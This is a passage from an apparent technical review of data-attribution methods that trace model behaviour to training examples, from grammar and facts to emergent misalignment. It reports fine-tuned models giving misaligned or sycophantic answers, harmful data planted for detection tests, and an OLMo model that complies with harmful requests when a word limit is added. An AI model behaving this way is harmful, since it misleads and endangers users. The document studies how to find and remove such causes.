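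Yu and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. Because the facts appear nowhere else, they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. For each fact taught by N documents, they measured the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top N. As N rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. When they added irrelevant documents worded like the queries, TRAK's share fell to almost zero. Representation similarity, which worked so well in Li and colleagues' experiments, did badly throughout. BM25, a standard keyword search, did well because the invented names made the right documents easy to match.

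A low score for one of 50 redundant documents may correctly predict leave-one-out retraining, since removing that document would change little, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know where the model learned the fact. To address this, Yu and colleagues took gradients of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which removes the shrinking factor, and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents mixed in, the share that a plain gradient dot product recovered rose from 0.01 to 1.00. On an existing benchmark of real facts, the log-odds gradients also improved the results of retraining tests for TRAK, EK-FAC and the dot product, by a factor of up to 4.9.

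### Hypotheses or predictions?

One could conclude from these problems that influence scores are only good for forming hypotheses. A high score would then be a reason to read a document or to retrain without it, but not evidence that the document caused anything. Li and colleagues are more pessimistic and call for different methods altogether. They suspect that earlier successes came more from the choice of case studies than from accurate estimates of influence. Their arithmetic task gives this some support, because a plain gradient dot product, which ignores curvature, found the right class 98% of the time.

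Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that the scores accurately predict how the finished model responds to a nudge, rather than the result of retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the failures on single examples largely to noise in the retrained models. The tests of SOURCE and MAGIC give stronger evidence that the scores can predict retraining, at least in the settings tested, because they compare predictions directly with retrained models. MAGIC's predictions matched the size of the effects as well as their order.

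Where nobody has made such a comparison, the cautious view seems right. The successes involve small models or fine-tuning, and most concern random groups of examples, so they provide little evidence about whether the top-ranked document in a pretraining corpus mattered. The estimates can still be good enough for many uses. For example, Koh and Liang flipped a tenth of the labels in a spam dataset, then checked emails in order of estimated influence and corrected the wrong labels. This repaired the dataset faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first, and a wrong guess only meant checking one email unnecessarily.

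MAGIC uses as much compute for each query as several training runs. To test a claim about causes, a researcher who already suspects a particular set of documents would therefore do better to retrain once or twice without them. MAGIC is more useful when there are too many candidate sets to test by retraining. Alternatively, the researcher can use a corpus small enough to retrain on repeatedly, or one in which they control which documents contain the relevant information.

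## Tracing grammar and facts to pretraining text

Researchers can check influence scores on pretraining text by removing a grammar rule or a fact from the corpus, retraining the model, and seeing whether the removed sentences get high influence scores. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this with small language models in *Under the Influence*. Sentences with the relevant grammar often ranked near the top, and sentences containing the relevant fact did so less often. Most of the other top-ranked sentences had something in common with the query. Separate retraining experiments suggest that such sentences help models learn grammar, but the evidence for facts is weaker.

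### Removing a rule or a fact from the corpus

The experiment starts with a property, such as reflexive pronouns. A filter splits the corpus into sentences with and without the property. One model trains on the whole corpus. A second model starts from the same initial weights but trains only on the sentences without the property. Both models are then tested on pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

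Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the items that the full model passed and the filtered model failed, because the full model probably learned to pass these from the removed sentences. For each item, they ranked training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

The models had the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Another model was trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The grammar tests covered four phenomena, including negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" and "ever" that usually need a negation or a question. The facts came from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 facts that each link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. To pass, a model had to rank the right answer above about 30 others in three different phrasings.

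The table gives the percentage of items that the largest Common Corpus model and the Wikipedia model each passed. Guessing would score 50% on grammar and almost nothing on facts.

| Property | Example pair | Full model | Filtered model | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" quantifiers | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 |
| Polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 |
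| Question word order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 18.8 | 15.1 | 52 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | as above | 20.5 | 17.3 | 261 |

The rows for facts cover only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences of the corpus. For each fact that the full model had learned, the filter removed every sentence naming both entities. It also removed sentences naming only one of them, unless that entity had 30,000 or more mentions.

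Even so, filtering barely lowered factual accuracy. The filtered Wikipedia model failed on 261 facts that the full model knew, but it also knew 158 that the full model didn't. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering caused some of these gains, because a model that sees fewer sentences about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Others may be due to chance, because the two models saw their data in different orders and each was trained only once. If chance causes losses as often as gains, up to 158 of the 261 lost facts could be due to chance rather than to the removed sentences.

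The grammar filters were imperfect too. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for "there" quantifiers caught 78% of the relevant sentences, and the ones it missed may be why the filtered model still did so well. The filter for question word order caught 62%, and only 62% of the sentences it flagged had the structure.

### Precision in the top ten

Sindlinger and colleagues compared three influence methods. Gradient similarity compares the gradients of a training sentence and a query without correcting for curvature. K-FAC, described in the previous section, approximates the curvature layer by layer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the third method, TrackStar, to search an entire pretraining corpus.

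TrackStar turns every text into a list of 65,536 numbers. It starts from the gradient of the loss on the text and divides each entry by that entry's typical size, so that a few weights with consistently large gradients don't dominate. It then shortens the list by random projection and applies a curvature correction, which shrinks the directions in which gradients are usually large. TrackStar estimates these directions from a mixture of training texts and queries. Test queries often share a template, such as "is located in the following country", and including them shrinks the directions that reflect only the template. Finally, TrackStar scales the numbers so that their squares sum to 1. A training text's score for a query is the dot product of their lists.

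Sindlinger and colleagues left out the division by typical size. They also compressed and rescaled the gradients for the other two methods. For the 5.6-billion-token model, the table shows the average percentage of the top ten that had the property.

| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" quantifiers | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Polarity items | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
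| Question word order | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

For facts, TrackStar did best and K-FAC came close, but precision was at most 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. That is still far better than chance, since 35% means that three or four of the top ten sentences, drawn from about five million, were relevant. To save computation, Sindlinger and colleagues kept all the sentences that the filter had linked to a fact but only about one in 30 of the other sentences in Common Corpus and one in 40 in Wikipedia. This made the task easier, and precision would probably be lower in a search of the full corpus, which contains many more irrelevant sentences. The grammar samples kept the original proportions.

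The baseline was BM25, the keyword search from the previous section, which gives rare words more weight. It scored 100% on reflexives, matched the best influence method on question word order, and did worse on everything else. The filter found reflexive sentences by looking for words such as "himself", and the two sentences in each test pair differ only in the reflexive, so searching for the differing word almost guarantees a perfect score. K-FAC also seems to rely on the specific word, because 96% of the reflexive sentences it retrieved contained the same reflexive as the query.

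The test put BM25 at a disadvantage on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so any sentence about France scored about as well as one that also mentioned Paris. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

Two implementations of the same formula can have similar precision, meaning they find the right type of sentence about equally often, yet disagree about which sentences mattered most. In a smaller trial, Sindlinger and colleagues applied the K-FAC approach in several ways that differ only in where they save computation. One of them, which compresses the query gradients instead of the training gradients, gave rankings that correlated with the others at only 0.20 to 0.75, but its precision was within six percentage points of the best.

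### Comparing a correct and an incorrect sentence

The figures above come from ranking training sentences by an *influence contrast*, the score for the correct sentence minus the score for the incorrect one. Most of the gradient for "The boy hurt himself" comes from features unrelated to the reflexive, such as boys, injuries and the sentence's short length. "The boy hurt herself" has the same features, so subtracting its score should leave mainly the effect of the reflexive.

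Suppose "The boy hurt his knee" scores 0.30 for the correct sentence and 0.29 for the incorrect one, while "He taught himself to cook" scores 0.20 and 0.05. Ranking by the score for the correct sentence alone puts "The boy hurt his knee" first, but ranking by the difference between the two scores (0.01 and 0.15) puts the sentence with the reflexive, "He taught himself to cook", first.

The contrast requires two sentences that differ only in the property of interest, and someone has to know which one is correct. A developer who wants to know why a model wrote a particular paragraph usually has no such pair. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there" quantifiers, question word order and facts. It did much worse for reflexives and polarity items, so the 30% and 51% in the table are too optimistic for anyone who has only the model's output.

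### Sentences that name half of a fact

When K-FAC ranked sentences for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten named only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% named both. In a further breakdown, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these named a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the rescaling, which gives a three-word fragment as much total weight as a long sentence, so a single name counts for a lot.

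Some of these sentences may be real evidence, because a model trained on many mentions of "Paris" is more likely to give it as an answer, whatever the question. The scoring was also stricter than the filter. A sentence had to name both entities to count as a hit, but the filter had also removed many sentences that named only one, so some of the apparent misses were part of the removed text.

Chang and colleagues found similar cases in an 8-billion-parameter model. The model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about another Alemayehu, a professor in California. The passage doesn't mention where Shumye died, but a model that associates the first name with Ethiopia could predict the capital. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam.

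Other results look like plain errors. TrackStar's top passage for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit was an advertisement for a comedy podcast. The invented facts in the experiments by Yu and colleagues are a clearer case because their source is known. One set of documents taught rules for sorting objects into queues. With the ordinary loss, a document that had taught the relevant rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500, and the highest scores within it went to the names of the objects rather than to the words for the outcome. Switching to log-odds gradients moved the document to 12th. Giving too much weight to names could also explain why sentences with a single name rank so highly for real facts.

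Grammar queries also retrieved partial matches. For reflexives, these included sentences like the one about the boy's knee, where "his" has to agree with "boy" much as "himself" would. For polarity items, some sentences had a negation but no polarity item, or the reverse. Sindlinger and colleagues call such sentences indirectly relevant, but resemblance doesn't show that a model learned from them. To test that, researchers would have to remove the sentences and train the model again.

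### Retraining without the indirect evidence

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran that test for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They then used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by how strongly each supported the model's preference for correct over incorrect test sentences. They excluded all direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the phenomenon itself, and took the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, as indirect evidence.

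For each phenomenon, they retrained all five models without these sentences and tested them on pairs not used in the ranking. Each retrained model had the same initial weights and data order as the original, which removes much of the chance variation that affects the comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues. For comparison, they also retrained models without 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, and others without the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest. For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence, they added a comparison with models retrained without 60,000 sentences chosen at random from that evidence. They retrained 270 models in total.

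The table gives accuracy on the test pairs for those five phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Nothing removed | Random | BM25 | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Passives | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
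| Superlative quantifiers | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 |

Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did, for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The gap ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points. BM25 found sentences with more of the test vocabulary, but removing them usually made little difference, so shared words can't explain the effect.

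The table doesn't show that an indirect sentence matters more than a direct one. The indirect sentences were the highest-ranked of their kind, while the direct ones were a random sample that left 13% to 87% of the direct evidence in place.

The boundary between direct and indirect evidence also depends on the filter. For one reflexive test, Dai and colleagues counted a sentence as direct only if its subject contained a relative clause, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". They therefore counted "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as indirect, although the other study's filter would have caught it. Some of the effect may come from sentences that most linguists would call direct.

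In some cases, accuracy fell well below the 50% expected from guessing. For sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", it dropped from 55% to 6%. A model that had only lost a rule might be expected to guess, but this one almost always preferred the wrong version, perhaps because of some superficial feature of the test. All the pairs for a phenomenon, including those used for the ranking, come from a few templates. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that when a model had learned the grammar poorly, the removal may have changed its preferences about the templates. For phenomena that the models had learned well, such as subject–verb agreement, the losses were smaller but easier to interpret.

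The experiment shows that EK-FAC can identify a large group of sentences that matters, even when few of them contain the phenomenon. It doesn't test the rank of any individual sentence. Retraining took most of the roughly 5,700 hours of training on H100 graphics processors, while computing the influence scores took 190 hours on a less powerful type.

### Facts in larger models

Retraining their 8-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute, so Chang and colleagues used a test called *tail-patching* instead. They trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They tested 5,415 facts this way, searching all 365 million passages of the model's pretraining corpus. They also checked how often the ten highest-ranked passages included one that stated the fact.

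| Method | Fact stated in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.04 points |

BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but worse at finding ones that move the model towards the right answer. In a separate search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose. Chang and colleagues conclude that whether a passage states a fact is different from how much it influences the model.

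However, tail-patching favours gradient methods. One more training step on a passage moves the model slightly along that passage's gradient, and gradient scores estimate the effect of such a move. The test also measures what the finished model could still learn from a passage, which may differ from what it learned from that passage during pretraining. If many passages repeat a fact, another step on one of them changes little. BM25 could therefore be better at finding where the model learned a fact, even though the passages it retrieves do worse in this test.

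The size of the search also matters. TRAK, the random-projection method, did well on fact tracing when it had to pick the right sentence from about 300 candidates. Chang and colleagues measured its performance with the *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages 1 for a correct sentence in first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. TRAK scored 0.40 on the small set and 0.001 on the 19.6 million sentences. They attribute most of the failure to the output function TRAK differentiates and to its lack of rescaling. Rescaling had the largest effect of the corrections they tested, because long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients.

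As models grew and trained on more text, TrackStar gave higher ranks to passages that state the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues may therefore have found low precision for facts partly because their models were small, with at most 356 million parameters.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Ranking a full pretraining corpus for one question would take about as much compute as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The larger model's questions were more obscure, so this difference doesn't contradict the trend with size.

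The answers to simple mathematical problems almost never appeared in the 500 most influential documents, but the top documents often explained a method. Documents with the formula or code for finding the slope of a line appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for the others. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models learn general procedures from such documents rather than looking up answers.

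Another possible explanation is that the documents that matter most for reasoning are rare, so a sample of 5 million may include hardly any of them. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because, for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained documents that stated the answer to one of the steps but ranked outside the top 500. They also confirmed by retraining that removing the documents with the highest EK-FAC scores lowers accuracy more than removing random ones, but they did this only with fine-tuning data, so their conclusion about pretraining still depends on the ranking.

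## Finding the fine-tuning examples behind broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on bad advice about one subject can make it misbehave on many others. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, has appeared in models trained on insecure code, wrong medical advice and examples of cheating at tasks. Harmless versions of the same datasets have no comparable effect, so extra training alone isn't the cause. One proposed explanation is that the model learned to represent a harmful character in earlier training, and that strengthening this character is an easy way to lower the loss on bad advice.

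In the grammar and fact experiments, researchers could check whether a retrieved sentence contained the right rule or name. They can't do that here, because every training example is bad advice and few resemble the questions on which the model later misbehaves. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test whether some examples matter more than others and whether influence scores can identify them. The scores predicted which examples mattered, but removing the worst fifth only slightly reduced the misbehaviour. Other studies of unwanted behaviour found that signals that don't use gradients sometimes work as well or better.

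### Scoring 5,900 pieces of bad advice

Paulo and colleagues trained on 5,900 examples from each of three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. Their main model was OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, which they fine-tuned with LoRA for one pass through the data. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each. The questions ranged from what it would do as ruler of the world to how to put out a pan of burning oil. A second model, Qwen 3 32B, rated every answer from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and ratings below 3 counted as misaligned.

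Fine-tuning on career advice raised the share of misaligned answers from less than 5% to about 45%. The rate was highest on safety questions, which ask for advice as the training examples do, so some of this broad misbehaviour is bad advice carried over to new subjects. But the model also gave misaligned answers to questions about its opinions and worldview.

Computing an influence score requires a number to differentiate, and the model doesn't compute its own misalignment. Paulo and colleagues therefore built a gradient from the ratings. Suppose three answers to one question receive ratings of 0, 3 and 9. The mean is 4, and subtracting each rating from it gives weights of 4, 1 and −5. They multiply the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its weight and add the results. This gives a direction that makes the worst answer more likely and the best one less likely. Because the weights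 sum to zero, anything the answers have in common, such as being in English, largely cancels out, as in the influence contrast for grammar. Here the model supplies both kinds of answer, so nobody has to write the contrasting text.

Paulo and colleagues then compared this gradient with the gradient of each training example, using both EK-FAC and gradient similarity, which leaves out the curvature correction. Because they built the query from the evaluation questions, the highest-scoring examples could have been ones that matter only for those questions. That doesn't seem to have happened, since a query built from half the questions worked about as well when they tested the models on all 44.

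### Removing a fifth of the data

For each way of filtering the data, Paulo and colleagues retrained 12 models, one for each combination of four sets of initial LoRA weights and three data orderings. The table gives the results for career advice. WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses, and it needs no gradients from the model under study.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
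|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Highest influence | about 40% |
| Lowest influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The examples are clearly not interchangeable, but removing the top-scored fifth does not repair the dataset, because 40% of the answers were still misaligned afterwards. Removing the lowest-scored fifth had a larger effect. Those examples apparently reduce misalignment when mixed with the others, although a model trained on them alone still becomes misaligned.

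The text of the examples suggests a reason. One of the highest-scored answers tells someone returning to customer service after a career gap to claim they were working undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the lowest-scored gives reasonable advice, telling a business analyst who wants to move into sales to read about negotiation and practise pitches with friends. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples on several qualities, and found that overconfidence and obvious wrongness correlated moderately with influence. Selecting training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence, so the two qualities are only part of the explanation.

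Results for the top and bottom fifths don't show whether the scores are informative for the examples in between. To test the whole ranking, Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by score, cut it into ten equal bins and trained separate models on each. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the highest-scored bin raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the lowest-scored bin reduced it by about 20. Across the ten bins, the rate generally fell as the scores fell, though not at every step.

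Some of this difference reflects how well the models learned the original task. A model trained on the full dataset gave bad answers to about 95% of new questions on the training subject, while one trained on the lowest-scored fifth did so for just under 80%. A high score may therefore partly reflect how efficiently an example teaches bad advice, rather than how much it spreads that advice to other subjects. The number of training steps is a less likely explanation, because repeating examples to keep that number constant hardly changed the filtering results.

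### Harmful labels and harmful effects

WildGuard was at a disadvantage in this test. It correctly flagged every example as unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues had to rank the examples by its predicted probabilities, which its developers hadn't calibrated for grading bad career advice. In the test with ten bins, these probabilities did order the examples, though usually less steeply than influence did. Paulo and colleagues accept that a better measure of harmfulness may exist.

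They therefore ran another test on a dataset that was half good advice and half bad, where the classifier should do well. WildGuard ranked a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. Yet models retrained without EK-FAC's top fifth of examples were slightly less misaligned than models retrained without WildGuard's. EK-FAC's top fifth contained fewer bad examples but contributed more to the misalignment.

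At least three-fifths of the bad examples remain after either filter, so it matters which ones the filter removes. The classifier is probably the better choice for a developer who can delete half the dataset, because it could remove nearly all the bad advice. Influence scores are more useful when every example looks harmful or when the developer needs to keep most of the data.

The same experiment casts doubt on a common way of testing attribution methods. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) followed up their negative results on influence functions by hiding 250 harmful examples among 4,750 harmless ones and counting how many each method found. On Llama-2 7B, harmful examples made up 5.6% of the top 100 for standard influence functions, about the same as random picking. The figure was 42.5% for LESS, which rescales gradients, and 99.6% for their own method, RepT.

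RepT describes each example by its activations at the last prompt token and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first response token. Both parts improved the results, so a gradient did help, though it was taken with respect to activations rather than weights. Li and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with weight gradients to response length. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, so they dominate any ranking that doesn't rescale the gradients.

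These scores show that RepT is very good at finding planted data. It took 0.37 hours on Llama-2 7B, compared with about 20 hours for standard influence functions. But like the earlier tests, this one scores methods on how well they match labels, and by that measure WildGuard would have easily beaten EK-FAC on the mixed advice.

### Scores borrowed from another model

On the three bad-advice datasets, correcting for curvature with EK-FAC separated the effects of high-scored and low-scored examples only slightly better than plain gradient similarity did. Paulo and colleagues therefore used gradient similarity, the faster method, to test ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. All ten became misaligned on the same data. For every model, removing the highest-scored fifth of examples led to less misalignment than removing the lowest-scored fifth,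 and for most models this gap was larger than with WildGuard.

The examples scored as most important varied between models. On car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and on career and educational advice it was sometimes negative. Between two training runs of the same model, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.85. Retraining confirmed the difference. OLMo's own scores generally changed its misalignment more than scores from Qwen or Llama models did, though those still had some effect. Scores didn't reliably transfer better between models from the same family, and they could transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the opposite direction.

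This result is perhaps the best evidence that gradients add information here. WildGuard gives a text the same score whatever model will train on it, so it can't capture differences between models. The result also means that a developer can't rely on a small model to choose the data for a large one, so the method takes more compute.

### Asking about a concept instead of an answer

Any gradient taken from an answer depends on that answer's wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that recommended buying a weapon when asked about revenge. Its answer also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech laws. Standard influence functions estimate which training examples made the whole answer likely, so text about laws or privacy can score highly even if it has nothing to do with violence.

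Kowal and colleagues replace the answer with a direction in the model's activations. The direction may come from a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations that indicates whether some trait is present, or from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that finds directions responding to recognisable patterns. If *v* is the direction for "evil" and *a* is the model's activations on the query at one layer, the score for a training example is, apart from its sign,

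∇(v · a) · H⁻¹ · ∇L

This is the ordinary influence formula with *v · a* as the output. It estimates how much an example moves the model along the "evil" direction, but not the example's effect on the other words in the answer.

For the revenge question, Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training text by theme. The leading themes were legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences with standard influence functions, but included slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality with the concept direction. When they filtered the data by theme and retrained, the "evil" trait changed more with the concept scores than with standard influence functions.

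A developer can also use the direction without computing any gradients. Kowal and colleagues derive two methods for doing this by simplifying their formula. They first drop the curvature. The chain rule then splits each remaining gradient into how the weights affect the activations and how the activations affect the output. Ignoring the weights' effect on the activations leaves *v · ∇ₐL*, which doesn't depend on the query and measures how strongly the loss on the training example pushes its activations along *v*.

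*Projection Difference* replaces that push with the difference between the activations on the training response and on the response the model would have written itself. *Vector Filter* drops the model's own response and measures only how far the training example lies along *v*, so it can give a high score to text that resembles what the model already writes, even though training on such text would change little.

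| Method | What it uses | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard influence | Gradient of an answer, with curvature | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Gradient along a concept direction, with curvature | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | Activations on the training response and the model's own | 142 |
| Vector Filter | Activations on the training response | 57 |

The first two timings exclude the work of estimating and inverting the curvature, so the real gap is larger. The simplifications discard a lot, and the derivation doesn't bound the resulting error, so experiments are needed to show whether the simplified methods work.

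Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and arithmetic problems with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the examples that each method scored highest or lowest, retrained the model and had a judge rate how evil its answers were. Removing examples chosen by Concept Influence changed the ratings most on all four datasets. The methods that need less compute beat standard influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training text resembles the harmful answers. On the arithmetic mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference became less reliable than standard influence functions.

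This pattern makes sense. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activations are little help in predicting what training on it will do, but its gradient at least describes a change to the weights. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradients when the training data and the behaviour are far apart, and probes when they are close. Another advantage of probes is that they work on the original model, so a developer can use them before fine-tuning.

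For sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), however, Projection Difference did best on opinions and medical advice. On Llama 3.1 8B, the methods based on directions generally beat standard influence functions for both traits. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the concept direction, and gradients seem to add most on unfamiliar data.

The comparison may also understate what standard influence functions can do. Kowal and colleagues took their gradients from the answers the judge rated highest for the trait. They didn't subtract the gradients of good answers, as the study of bad advice did. Doing so might have reduced the influence of irrelevant words.

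In a test on real data, the method that needs the least compute, Vector Filter, worked best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant Conversations, a volunteer-written collection in which 2% to 3% of the text is toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. None of the gradient methods matched this. A probe should do well on this kind of data because toxic conversations resemble toxic answers.

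### A harmful behaviour that arose by accident

Experimenters chose the bad data in most of these studies, but *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines a fault that nobody introduced on purpose. It compares two published versions of OLMo 2 7B, from before and after *preference training*. Each example in this stage is a prompt with an accepted and a rejected response, and training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one.

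Both versions of the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request also included "no more than 50 words", the earlier version still refused, but the later one complied 95% of the time. Adding instructions about length or format to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

To find the cause, Goodfire collected 150 prompts on which only the later version complied. For each prompt, the researchers ran both versions' responses through the earlier model, averaged the activations over each response and subtracted one average from the other. They then averaged these differences over all 150 prompts to get a probe for the harmful behaviour. To check the probe, they added it to the earlier model's activations. The model then complied with more harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly any more of those without one.

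They represented each training example in the same way, as the activations on its accepted response minus those on its rejected response, and ranked the examples by their similarity to the probe. In the top-ranked examples, the accepted response complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4o, which chose the accepted responses by grading answers from a pool of 20 language models, often graded compliant answers higher than refusals.

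Goodfire then removed the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 examples and repeated the preference training. The rate of harmful responses on 120 separate prompts from real users fell by 63%, with no noticeable decline in mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those examples reduced the rate by 78%, but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Swapping rewrites the data instead of changing its weight, which matters in the next section. Removing all examples involving four of the 20 source models reduced the rate by 84%.

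Goodfire also ranked the data separately with LESS, the gradient method from the planted-data test, and with a language model that judged how toxic each response was. Removing the probe's top 30,000 examples reduced harmful responses more than removing the same number chosen by either alternative. At the smallest number of removals, however, both alternatives did better than the probe.

Gradients added nothing to the largest reduction, but Goodfire tested only one gradient method, LESS. To save computation, it trained the LoRA matrices for LESS on 5% of the data and compressed the gradients by random projection. A full influence calculation might have done better, but it would have required more computation.

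Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, Goodfire started from 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 responses to each, with and without the formatting instruction, from both versions of the model. Another language model then scored all 3.2 million responses. The probe and LESS used the same 150 prompts, so their costs can be compared fairly. The judge didn't need these prompts, so it may well be the cheapest of the three if the search is included.

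### Toxic words in ordinary web text

Harmful text is harder to find when it makes up a small part of otherwise ordinary documents. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text. They averaged the gradients of thousands of toxic sentence completions to form a query, used EK-FAC to score every training example against it, removed the highest-scored examples and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half reduced toxicity by 33% but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

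Coalson and colleagues found that many high-scoring documents were full of common words and punctuation. They made two main changes to the scores. First, they subtracted the average gradient of non-toxic completions from the query, for the same reason that the bad-advice study balanced bad answers against good ones. Second, they scored individual tokens instead of whole examples, which is simple because a document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses. A single insult in a 2,000-token document can then score highly even if the rest of the document does not.

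Picking the highest-scored tokens still didn't work well, so Coalson and colleagues prioritised documents with many high-scored tokens, included one neighbouring token on each side and limited the selection to 2% of the corpus. During training, they penalised the model for giving these tokens a high probability instead of just ignoring them.

The full method greatly reduced toxicity, but the penalty accounts for much of the improvement. The table separates the two for Pythia-410M, a larger model in the same family. It gives the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic completion out of 25. The classifier, Detoxify, also graded the completions.

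| Treatment of the training data | Prompts with a toxic completion |
|---|---|
| None | 57.5% |
| Replace examples that the classifier flags | 33.4% |
| Ignore tokens selected by influence | 26% |
| Penalise tokens selected by influence | 8.5% |

Ignoring tokens selected by influence beat the classifier by about seven percentage points. Penalising those tokens instead added a further gain more than twice as large. No baseline applied a similar penalty to text flagged by the classifier, so the large final improvement isn't evidence that gradients are better at finding toxic text. Even the seven-point gain may come partly from selecting individual tokens, since the classifier judged whole examples.

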